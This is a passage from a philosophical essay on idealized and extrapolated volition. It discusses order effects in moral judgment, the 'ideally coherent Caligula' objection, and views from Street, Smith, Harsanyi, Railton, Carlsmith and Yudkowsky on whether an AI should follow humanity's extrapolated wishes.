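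Connie Rosati raised a related objection in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person's character affects what she notices and feels when she takes in information. A timid woman can't learn how mountaineering feels to a bold one while she remains timid. A version of her who could appreciate every life would need incompatible traits. And if that version had changed enough to acquire them, it would be unclear why the timid woman should care what that version wanted.

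A defender might require only the information relevant to the decision. Daniel doesn't need to know what it is like to grow up Amish to decide whether to kill Leo. This restriction deals with many of Sobel's and Rosati's cases, but it doesn't help Daniel much, because what Leo did to his brother is relevant by any standard.

The post on ideal advisers by crazy88 and a co-author offers another reply on behalf of extrapolated volition. It borrows a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates with different views bargain and vote, as in a parliament. Each delegate can bring a limited range of experience, so no single mind has to hold every life. In Daniel's parliament, one delegate would have calmed down first and another would have heard the news first. They would disagree about killing Leo, though they might both settle for seeing him arrested. That compromise would be sensible,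 but it would depend on how many delegates of each kind the designers had admitted and on whose view prevailed if the bargaining failed.

### Order effects among philosophers

None of this shows that order affects real moral reflection. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman looked for such effects in people who think about morality professionally. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave hypothetical scenarios in varying orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one scenario, Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one person. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path.

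Most people judge pushing the man to be worse than throwing the switch. But among the philosophers who read Push first, 73% rated the two acts the same, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. Those who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch more harshly too, whereas those who had accepted the switch didn't go on to accept the push. The order shifted the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

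After the scenarios, the researchers asked about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. Philosophers often use it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports a bigger shift when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of scenarios, about moral luck. When both pairs were ordered to encourage different ratings within each pair, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were ordered to encourage equal ratings. Among philosophers with a doctorate who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

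This looks rather like what happens to W. On Schwitzgebel's interpretation, the order influenced how some philosophers judged the cases, and they then adopted whichever principle justified their judgment. A principle adopted this way could shape later judgments, so the accidental order of the cases would have produced a settled conviction.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for conditions that would weaken the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half spent about twice as long on the scenarios, but the order affected them just as much. Among all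 participants, 45% rated Push and Switch equally when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first.

Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order either. Many of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about these cases, but the order influenced them no less than it did the rest. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 56% gave equal ratings when Switch came second and 26% when it came first. This shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, although the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

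Wording mattered even more than order. The researchers described a disaster expected to kill several hundred people and offered a choice between saving some of them for certain and gambling on saving them all. Of the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described by how many would die, but 32% did when equivalent options were described by how many would be saved. This is close to what we would expect from Velleman's objection, since both groups had the same information about the expected results.

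However, the 2015 study did not reproduce the order effect on principles. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of the others. The researchers had too few participants in the conditions closest to the original study to test the earlier result properly, and they describe their findings about principles as mixed. So there is good evidence that order affects judgments about particular cases, but much weaker evidence that people then base lasting principles on those judgments.

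Critics have questioned what the order effects show. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that someone may learn from the first scenario and reasonably judge the second differently. They added that perception shows order effects too, yet people still trust their eyes. Schwitzgebel replied that experts are unlikely to learn much from a brief and familiar scenario, and that what matters is how large and common the effects are. Regina Rini asked why philosophers who had known these cases for years didn't just repeat their usual answers. She suspects that those whose answers changed may have had no settled view, and may be reluctant to admit this on a questionnaire.

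Some philosophers had hoped that their training would protect them from such influences. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post on later research, calls this argument the *expertise defense*. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann have since compared ethicists with laypeople on five known biases. The ethicists were subject to some of the biases but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

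The most important limitation in Daniel's case is that the experiments lasted minutes. Schwitzgebel agrees that reading two scenarios probably has no lasting effect on a philosopher, but he worries that the same person might answer differently on another day. Daniel's result, by contrast, is permanent. Over fifty years of reflection, such accidents might cancel out or become fixed, and the experiments don't show which would happen.

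### When there is no answer to get right

Even a lasting order effect would be less troubling if there were an independent fact about what Daniel ought to want. A detective may suspect different people depending on which witness she hears first, but who is guilty doesn't depend on her reasoning. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines *idealizing subjectivism*, the theory that something is valuable for a person because they would value it after some idealizing procedure. On this theory, what Daniel ought to want does depend on the procedure, so if two procedures lead to different values, we can't say that one of them missed the truth unless something else has already singled out the right procedure.

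Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn him into one too. If he reads it, he will think that it opened his eyes, but beforehand he may well regard it as brainwashing. Full information would seem to require reading it. Carlsmith warns that even someone who eventually reads every book and has every experience may still end up with different values depending on the order. Ordinary lives are like this, as in his example of someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians.

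He considers three places to look for the right procedure. The first is the world, but a person who knew every fact would still have to decide between conflicting desires. The second is the person's present attitudes, but these may conflict about procedures too. The third is the attitudes the person would have once idealized, but appealing to those is circular in the same way as asking an improved Fred what to include. Many procedures would also produce people who approved of them. "Self-ratification is too cheap," he writes. Daniel's two endings are a small example, because he would approve of whichever one he reached.

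Adding reviewers doesn't remove the difficulty. Carlsmith imagines letting ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step, then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years. Daniel's reviewers would also have to learn about Leo at some point in their own reflection, and they might reach different conclusions depending on when they did, as he does.

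### Letting Daniel's preferences set the order

Daniel may have second-order desires that could settle the matter. The economist Amartya Sen proposed in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people can rank sets of preferences as well as the options they choose between. Daniel could compare the man who spares Leo with the man who kills him and say which he would rather be.

But to compare the two men properly, he needs to understand why the second one kills, so someone would have to tell him what Leo did, and that would already begin one of the two orders. His hatred would rise to 6, and he would make the comparison while leaning towards killing. If nobody tells him, his hatred stays at 4 and he probably favours the man who spares Leo.

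A more careful questioner could avoid this by leaving out the details. She could tell Daniel that he will soon learn something that will make him much angrier with Leo, and ask whether he wants to settle what sort of man he is before or after he hears it. He might say "before", because he knows how he behaves in a rage. Or he might say "after", because he doesn't want to let go of a grievance without knowing how serious it is. Either answer would give Daniel's own reason for choosing an order, which the designers' preference could not provide.

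Daniel's preference about the order would still not be conclusive. Carlsmith asks why a person's preferences about procedures should have authority over his other desires, when they are desires too. Watson had made much the same objection to Frankfurt. Carlsmith adds that people can also be wrong about procedures, and may reasonably abandon a procedure on finding that it would make them lose something they cherish. Daniel might choose "after", then learn that he would end up killing a man, and take this as a sign that he had chosen badly. He should be free to change his answer. If he would just as readily change it back, his preferences haven't settled the order.

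A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests taking small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. We can try this on Daniel by dividing each correction into four equal parts. Each part of K adds 0.5 to his hatred, and each part of W reduces the weaker attitude by about 16%, so four parts together would halve it. If he alternates between K and W, his hatred ends at about 3.3 when he begins with K and about 3.6 when he begins with W. Both are below 5, so he spares Leo either way.

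Small steps make Daniel's result more stable, and they may well also be a good idea because he could stop when something seemed wrong. But they favour the attitude that was stronger at the start. Hearing the news in instalments lets him calm down each time before his anger can outweigh his conviction. A friend of his brother's might complain that someone had managed Daniel's feelings for him. Alternating in small steps is also only one of the possible orders.

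### Keeping what every order agrees on

Another response is to ignore any conclusion that depends on the order of reflection. Carlsmith expects a person's many idealized selves to agree about a good deal, even if they disagree about much else. Hardly any of his own would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake for him. Both Daniels might want Leo kept away from the brother and the brother to have good medical care. Someone could act on those wishes without knowing which Daniel to believe.

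The possible selves agree on less as one allows more variation. Ten corrections can be made in 3,628,800 orders, and including different ways of presenting each fact would add many more possibilities. One of these may produce a Daniel who doesn't care about his brother. Carlsmith is content to rely on what most of the plausible selves want, which avoids giving one strange result a veto. But one then has to decide which selves are plausible and how many of each to count, as in Daniel's parliament. Strict agreement also doesn't answer Daniel's question of whether to kill Leo.

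Yudkowsky would not object to a rule that tried a second order of evaluation if the wishes of humankind did not cohere when extrapolated in the first. If the second order also failed, the result would count as humankind not wanting anything. He limited the search to two orders and a choice of how far to extrapolate, since designers who searched many possibilities for a result they liked would be gerrymandering. The rule suits a case in which the first order produces no answer. For Daniel, either order produces a clear answer, so the rule would stop after the first and miss the different answer from the other. Anyone using it on one person should run both orders even when the first seems to work.

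Yudkowsky also thought that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He suggested surveying these endpoints to see whether one obviously stood out. If none did, he said "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. That is reasonable when all the endpoints are pleasant, but in one of Daniel's a man is dead, and calling that endpoint worse requires a standard other than either Daniel's approval of himself.

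### Waiting, and choosing

Where the extrapolation gives no firm answer, Yudkowsky would have the machine leave options open and wait for people to decide. A young system that met too much chaos should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down rather than guess. In Daniel's case this favours sparing Leo for now, for the same reason that caution favoured sparing Steve.

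Waiting doesn't always keep both options open, however. Suppose Ruth would choose music if she first thought about her talent, and the shop if she first thought about her parents' old age. If the music school admits nobody over 25 and she is already 25, a helper who waits a year for her to decide has chosen the shop for her. The helper could ask the school to hold a place for her, but sometimes no place is available.

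Carlsmith prefers to let the person choose. He thinks that idealized selves are useful advisers, and that a person has to decide how far to trust each of them. One of his friends was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced him. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. He admits that he has not worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary when it has no standard to meet.

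This gives up much of extrapolation's appeal, which was that it could correct people's present choices. But Daniel can still learn that what he dealt with first would determine whether he spared Leo or killed him, and that he would end up content either way. Neither of the two Daniels in the example knew this, though full information should surely have included it. Knowing it gives him less reason to treat his later contentment as evidence that he chose well, and more reason to examine what each version of him would say about Leo.

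Daniel may still be subject to the order effect after he learns about it. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post asked whether philosophers would revise their answers after hearing about order effects, and Schwitzgebel didn't know. He thought the information might well reduce the effect, but could also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. The Daniel who heard about his brother first may respond to learning about the effect by saying he was lucky to hear about his brother in time. The present Daniel has not committed himself to that response, so it would be best to tell him about both endings before either correction begins.

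## A person who endorses cruelty after full reflection

Daniel's reflection could end with Leo alive or dead, depending on the order of its steps. A more troubling case is a person who would decide to hurt people whatever the order. He would have no false beliefs to correct and no wish to be kinder that others could appeal to. Fred repudiated his decision to kill Steve once his hatred had faded, but this person would look back on his life and regret only that he had spared some people.

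Philosophers call such a person the *ideally coherent Caligula*, after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. Gibbard introduced him in *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), in a discussion of lectures by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. This Caligula aims to make other people suffer, makes no mistakes about how to do it, and feels no inner conflict over it. Korsgaard had argued, following Kant, that such a man can't be consistent. On her view, anyone who pursues his own ends must value his capacity to choose them, and he can't value that capacity in himself while denying its value in everyone else. But Caligula may think his ends are worth pursuing simply because they are his, and attach no value to his victims' ends. He will be annoyed if they attach no value to his ends either, but their attitude doesn't contradict anything he believes.

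If Caligula is possible, a flawless extrapolation of his will would call for torture.

### Street on Caligula's reasons

The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that Caligula would have reason to torture people, a view she defended in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) as part of a theory called *constructivism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that any truths about what people ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. In Street's version, something is a reason for you if your judgment that it is one survives scrutiny in light of your other judgments about reasons. Ruth is right to think her parents' old age is a reason to stay in the shop if that judgment holds up against everything else she thinks she has reason to do. Which judgments hold up depends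 on the values a person starts with, and Caligula's include a love of cruelty.

Street's theory closely resembles Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition, since both correct a person's attitudes by that person's own standards. Anyone who finds Street's conclusion about Caligula intolerable should therefore be uneasy about extrapolated volition too.

Street's title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preference looks both consistent and irrational, though he may be less consistent than he seems. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street considers a version of him whose preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation he scheduled. His earlier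 and later preferences then conflict. The post agrees that this complicates the case, but proposes a different reading of Parfit's example. Caligula's case needs similar care. If we picture him as a man who lies awake in shame, or who tortures people to forget his own humiliations, we are picturing someone who might well not endorse cruelty after full reflection.

*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about another of Street's articles, lists four replies she makes to people who find her conclusion repugnant. First, almost no real person would meet the conditions. Second, if we imagined Caligula in full detail, his reasons might seem less counterintuitive. Third, his reason to torture gives nobody else a reason to approve, so the rest of us can still condemn him. Fourth, we would be entitled to stop him.

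The reply about actual human beings is probably correct. A real sadist may also love his brother or resent being cheated, and further reflection could start from those attitudes. Designers who conclude that someone is a coherent Caligula have therefore probably misunderstood someone whose values conflict. But they would still need to decide what to do if they met a real one. The appeal to detail is weaker, because a full picture of Caligula would include his victims, and paying attention to them is unlikely to make his reasons look better. Street's case depends mostly on our right to condemn and stop him, which she doesn't derive from anything in Caligula's own will.

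The legal theorist Ronald Dworkin, whom Street was answering, thought this conceded too much. Most people believe that it would be wrong for Caligula to torture others for fun, whatever he thought. *Moral realism*, the view that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, preserves this belief most directly. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, argues that people are less consistently realist than philosophers have assumed. Experimenters test this by asking whether, when two people disagree, at least one of them must be mistaken. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants mostly classed both early abortion and robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as moral issues, but they treated the abortion question as objective in only 15% of cases and the robbery question in 60% to 85%. They would presumably treat torture for fun more like the robbery, so the finding does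 little to support Street's view of Caligula.

Her main argument against realism is that evolution shaped our moral attitudes, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes matched truths that don't depend on attitudes. A commenter on the blog post adds that realists must also explain why anyone should follow such truths instead of their own desires. This is a serious problem for extrapolation, because if such truths exist, a Caligula who "knew more" would know that torture is wrong, but he might find the fact uninteresting and go on as before.

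Constructivists face a different difficulty. If "torture is wrong" meant only that torture is wrong by the speaker's standards, Caligula could agree that it is wrong by ours and torture people anyway. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, argues that constructivists can handle Caligula well, especially if they accept *non-indexical contextualism*. On this account of language, Caligula affirms the same claim that his critics deny, so they really disagree, although whether each of them speaks truly depends on that speaker's standards. Barros's proposal still doesn't show that Caligula is mistaken by his own standards, and extrapolating his will can correct only mistakes of that kind.

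### Smith on convergence

Michael Smith offered a more hopeful theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, meaning she had no false beliefs, had all relevant true ones, and deliberated correctly. This is much like Railton's account of A+, but Smith adds that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires about what to do in any circumstances. This allows for differences in taste, because a person's tastes are part of the circumstances. Fully rational people could all agree that a beer drinker should go to the pub and a wine drinker to the wine bar. They would also have to agree about what someone with Caligula's tastes should do, and Smith would expect them to agree that such a person should leave others alone.

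For this to work, good reasoning has to lead people to agree, however different their initial desires. Smith thinks correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, as people do when they look for a principle behind their particular judgments. He also points out that moral argument has often produced agreement, for example about slavery. He discusses a successful criminal who believes he has reason to get rich whatever it does to other people, and accuses him of intellectual arrogance for continuing to believe this though almost everyone disagrees.

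Critics reject the claim that good reasoning leads people to share desires. In *Michael Smith and the Daleks* (1999), James Lenman raised the problem using the exterminating aliens of the television series *Doctor Who*, and David Sobel questioned the same claim in an article that year. Coherence requires only that a person's desires fit together, whatever they are. If anything, Caligula's are more unified than most people's, since he has organised his whole life around one aim. The agreement about slavery may also have depended on sympathies that the people arguing already shared. Huck would probably change his mind about slavery because he can't harden himself against someone he has clearly pictured, whereas Caligula pictures people clearly so that he can hurt them more.

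The charge of arrogance applies only if Caligula and his critics are trying to answer the same question. A doctor who ignores every other doctor's opinion about a tumour is arrogant, because all of them are trying to find out what the tumour is. Caligula can say that other people don't know more than he does about what to do with prisoners and only want something different.

Smith takes a large risk by relying on convergence, because he grants that if fully rational people would not converge, nobody has reasons of the kind he describes. A single possible Caligula would then deprive everyone else of their moral reasons, including their reasons to stop him. Street's theory preserves those reasons but implies that Caligula has reasons to be cruel. Smith could still be right that most human beings would agree after long enough reflection. That would help Yudkowsky's project, but someone would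 still have to extrapolate a particular man's will to know whether it excludes cruelty.

### A cruelty that a false belief held back

Conrad has guarded prisoners for thirty years and has never hit one. He believes that his dead grandfather is watching him, and that striking a defenceless man is wrong because it would shame the old man. When designers extrapolate his will, they remove this belief. The resulting Conrad starts beating prisoners and enjoys it.

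He now behaves like Caligula. The designers may have discovered what he was already like, for example if he always volunteered for the searches that were likely to end in a fight and felt a thrill when a colleague hit someone. But if there were no such signs, the cruelty may be new. A man who suddenly loses a belief he has lived by can become bitter, and may then do things he never wanted to do before.

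Even if Conrad always had the wish, it doesn't follow that his will was always cruel. His belief about his grandfather gave him a reason not to hit anyone, and because he hit nobody for thirty years, he had the chance to get to know the prisoners and come to dislike seeing them hurt. Removing the belief should leave that dislike intact. If the dislike has gone too, the designers have done more than correct a mistake. Conrad might also have found other reasons for decency if he had lost his belief gradually, and, as with Daniel, the result could depend on whether he found those reasons before or after losing the belief.

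The designers could have asked him beforehand whether he would still want to be a man who hit nobody if his grandfather turned out not to be watching. If he had said yes, then he had learned not to hit people because of his grandfather, but he also had another reason not to, and designers who turned him into a brute would have altered him. If he had honestly said that he would then do as he liked, they would have discovered something ugly about him.

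They would still have no grounds for treating Conrad as another Caligula. Conrad has only just lost his belief and has thought very little about what to put in its place. He may be disgusted with himself within a year. Caligula has reflected for as long as he needed and is still satisfied with his cruelty.

### Leaving malice out of the count

The economist John Harsanyi would have accepted that Caligula prefers cruelty but refused to count that preference. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he argued that society should satisfy people's *true preferences* as far as it can, meaning the preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This is very close to an extrapolated will. But he also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice by a separate rule, so he evidently didn't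 expect these improvements to remove all malice.

Suppose that 10,000 spectators would each gain one unit of satisfaction from watching lions tear a man apart, and that he would lose 5,000. If we add up everyone's gains and losses, the result is a net gain of 5,000 units. Harsanyi would count the spectators' gains as zero if they want to see the man suffer out of malice, leaving only the man's loss. He argued that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. Harsanyi still considered a cruel person part of the moral community, and excluded only the malicious part of that person's personality.

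This is an answer to the authority question, so Harsanyi can accept that the malice belongs to the spectators and that they would enjoy the show. Their enjoyment is the gain he leaves out. But he gives up the claim that an informed and rational will always has authority, since he overrules it when it is malicious.

However, the exclusion is too narrow to protect the man. Some spectators may bear him no ill will. They like lions and don't care what happens to him. Their enjoyment is callous but not malicious, so Harsanyi's rule as stated would count it, and ten thousand such spectators would produce the same surplus as before.

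The political theorist Robert Goodin examined such exclusions in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished between filters on the inputs to a decision, which discard some preferences before anyone adds them up, and filters on its outputs, such as constitutional rights, which forbid some results however many people want them. An output filter handles the case of the lion lovers, because a right not to be eaten protects the man whether the crowd hates him or has only come for the animals.

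Goodin also argued that laundering can respect people's preferences, because people have preferences about their own preferences and may want some of them ignored. Fred might ask others to disregard his hatred of Steve, and leaving it out would then follow from his own will. Caligula would make no such request. Goodin added that people launder their own preferences in public debate, where they have to give reasons that others could accept. This may restrain someone who is embarrassed by what he wants, but Caligula would learn to say that his tortures deter crime. Anyone who leaves Caligula's cruelty out of the count has to do it for other people's sake and against Caligula's will.

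### Good for Caligula and still wrong

Railton has less need to exclude Caligula's wants, because he uses informed wants to determine only what is good for the person who has them. *Moral Realism* bases moral rightness on what would be rational from a social point of view that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, so torture could be good for Caligula and still be morally wrong.

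Railton also denies that moral requirements automatically give everyone a reason to obey. He can agree with Street that Caligula may have no reason to stop, and still say that he is acting wrongly. On the help question, Railton must then admit that someone who brought Caligula a victim might really be helping him, but on the authority question, that help would not justify anything by itself. Railton accepts a person's informed will as an authority on that person's own good, but not on how he may treat others.

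Many people will resist the admission about help, perhaps because they feel that a life of torturing people is wretched even for a man who loves it. A philosopher can agree with them if she thinks that friendship and kindness are good for everyone, whether or not they want them, but she then abandons the full-information account of a person's good. If she keeps that account and hopes that an informed Caligula would feel wretched, she has changed the example, which stipulates that he endorses cruelty after full reflection.

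A harder problem for Railton is that the social point of view includes the spectators. If it adds up everyone's interests, and the spectators have a real interest in seeing the man eaten, the interests of a large enough crowd could again outweigh his. Separating a person's good from what is right stops Caligula from deciding what is right on his own, but it doesn't protect a victim from ten thousand people like Caligula unless something else limits how the interests combine.

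### When most people stay cruel

Yudkowsky's machine would follow the wishes of humankind, so a lone Caligula would lose, though not merely because he was outnumbered. Yudkowsky also weighs how strong and clear people's wishes are, and says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Caligula's wish is as strong and unmuddled as a wish can be. But the people he wants to torture oppose it just as strongly, and Yudkowsky makes it easier to block a wish than to carry one out.

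Yudkowsky also has a general reason to expect hatred to lose out when people's wishes are combined. People hate different enemies, so their hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

This is comforting only if the danger comes from hatred. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that just 20% of people are nice or would become nice on reflection, and that the other 80% have what he calls "bastard volitions". Ordinary selfishness would keep the 80% from voting for anything that hurt themselves. But they might vote to let anyone with computing power do whatever he likes with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. That rule wouldn't hurt the voters, and its victims don't exist yet, so they have no wishes for the machine to extrapolate. The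 80% wouldn't need to share an enemy or hate anyone to pass it, since their indifference would be enough. They might also vote to exclude the other 20% from the process, or to make sure that the 20% grew up equally selfish.

Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that a person would still endorse cruelty after full reflection, but he declines to give the machine a rule against it. Such a rule would add complexity and another chance of error, and it might forbid something that made more sense than the people who wrote it realised. To a correspondent who thinks some rights should hold whatever the majority wants, he replies that the machine can learn about those rights only from people who believe in them. A right may not be upheld if most people's extrapolated wills don't recognise it. He thinks humankind would probably give itself a bill of rights, but that he would get at least three wrong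 if he wrote down ten himself.

He does allow the programmers to refuse. They can shut the machine down before it acts, or appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a refusal, they could try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised generic human with an initial push towards altruism. He would permit perhaps three attempts in all, again to prevent gerrymandering.

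Other people's extrapolated wills overrule a lone Caligula's, so the extrapolated will of humankind keeps its authority. A Last Judge who says no to the 80% is relying on her own conscience, because humankind's extrapolated will has just approved the torture. This fits Yudkowsky's willingness to refuse help with some things that people coherently want, but it means that the final protection against cruelty comes from outside the extrapolation.

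He argues that a veto is permissible because stopping the machine leaves humanity no worse off than before, while a rule is not because it imposes the programmers' morality on everyone's future. This is a good reason to keep a long moral code out of the machine, but a weaker reason to leave out a ban on creating people in order to torture them. The programmers could misjudge which beings are conscious or what counts as torture, but it is hard to believe that the ban itself would be one of the three mistakes.

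### What a victim can say

Suppose Livia, one of Caligula's prisoners, begs a guard to let her out. The guard replies that experts have correctly extrapolated Caligula's will, and that he would still want her on the rack if he were fully informed and had thought about it for a long time. This reply is absurd, because Livia begged to be let out because of what the rack would do to her, not because Caligula would regret it.

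This suggests a simpler response to the whole example, which is that the limits on what anyone may do to Livia never depended on Caligula's will, just as Steve's claim to be protected from Fred didn't depend on Fred's. We can then concede that the cruelty is Caligula's own, that satisfying it would benefit him, and that he has made no mistake in his reasoning, without weakening Livia's protection.

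A constructivist can accept this response, but she has to say where the limits come from. For Street, they can come from the standpoint of the guard, or of anyone else who cares what happens to Livia, so they depend on somebody's will, though not Caligula's. For a realist, they don't depend on anyone's will. The difference matters if everyone with any power is indifferent to Livia, as in Yudkowsky's 80%. Being right wouldn't free her on either view, but a realist can say that the whole majority is mistaken, while Street can condemn them only from a standpoint they don't share.

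Some people will still feel that something is missing unless Caligula himself has a reason to stop. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive that would lead him to change. Williams thought we could call such a man selfish or brutal, but would be bluffing if we insisted that he had a reason to be nicer to her. If we give up that claim, we lose one way of arguing with Caligula, though it probably wouldn't have persuaded him.

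When we decide what to do with Caligula, it is also more honest to admit that the cruelty is his own. Suppose a doctor could make him gentle by operating on his brain. If she said that his real self was kind and wanted the operation, she would be impersonating him in Berlin's sense, because he understands perfectly and refuses. She may still have a case for operating, but it has to rest on protecting the people he would otherwise hurt, and she would have to explain why locking him up wouldn't protect them just as well.
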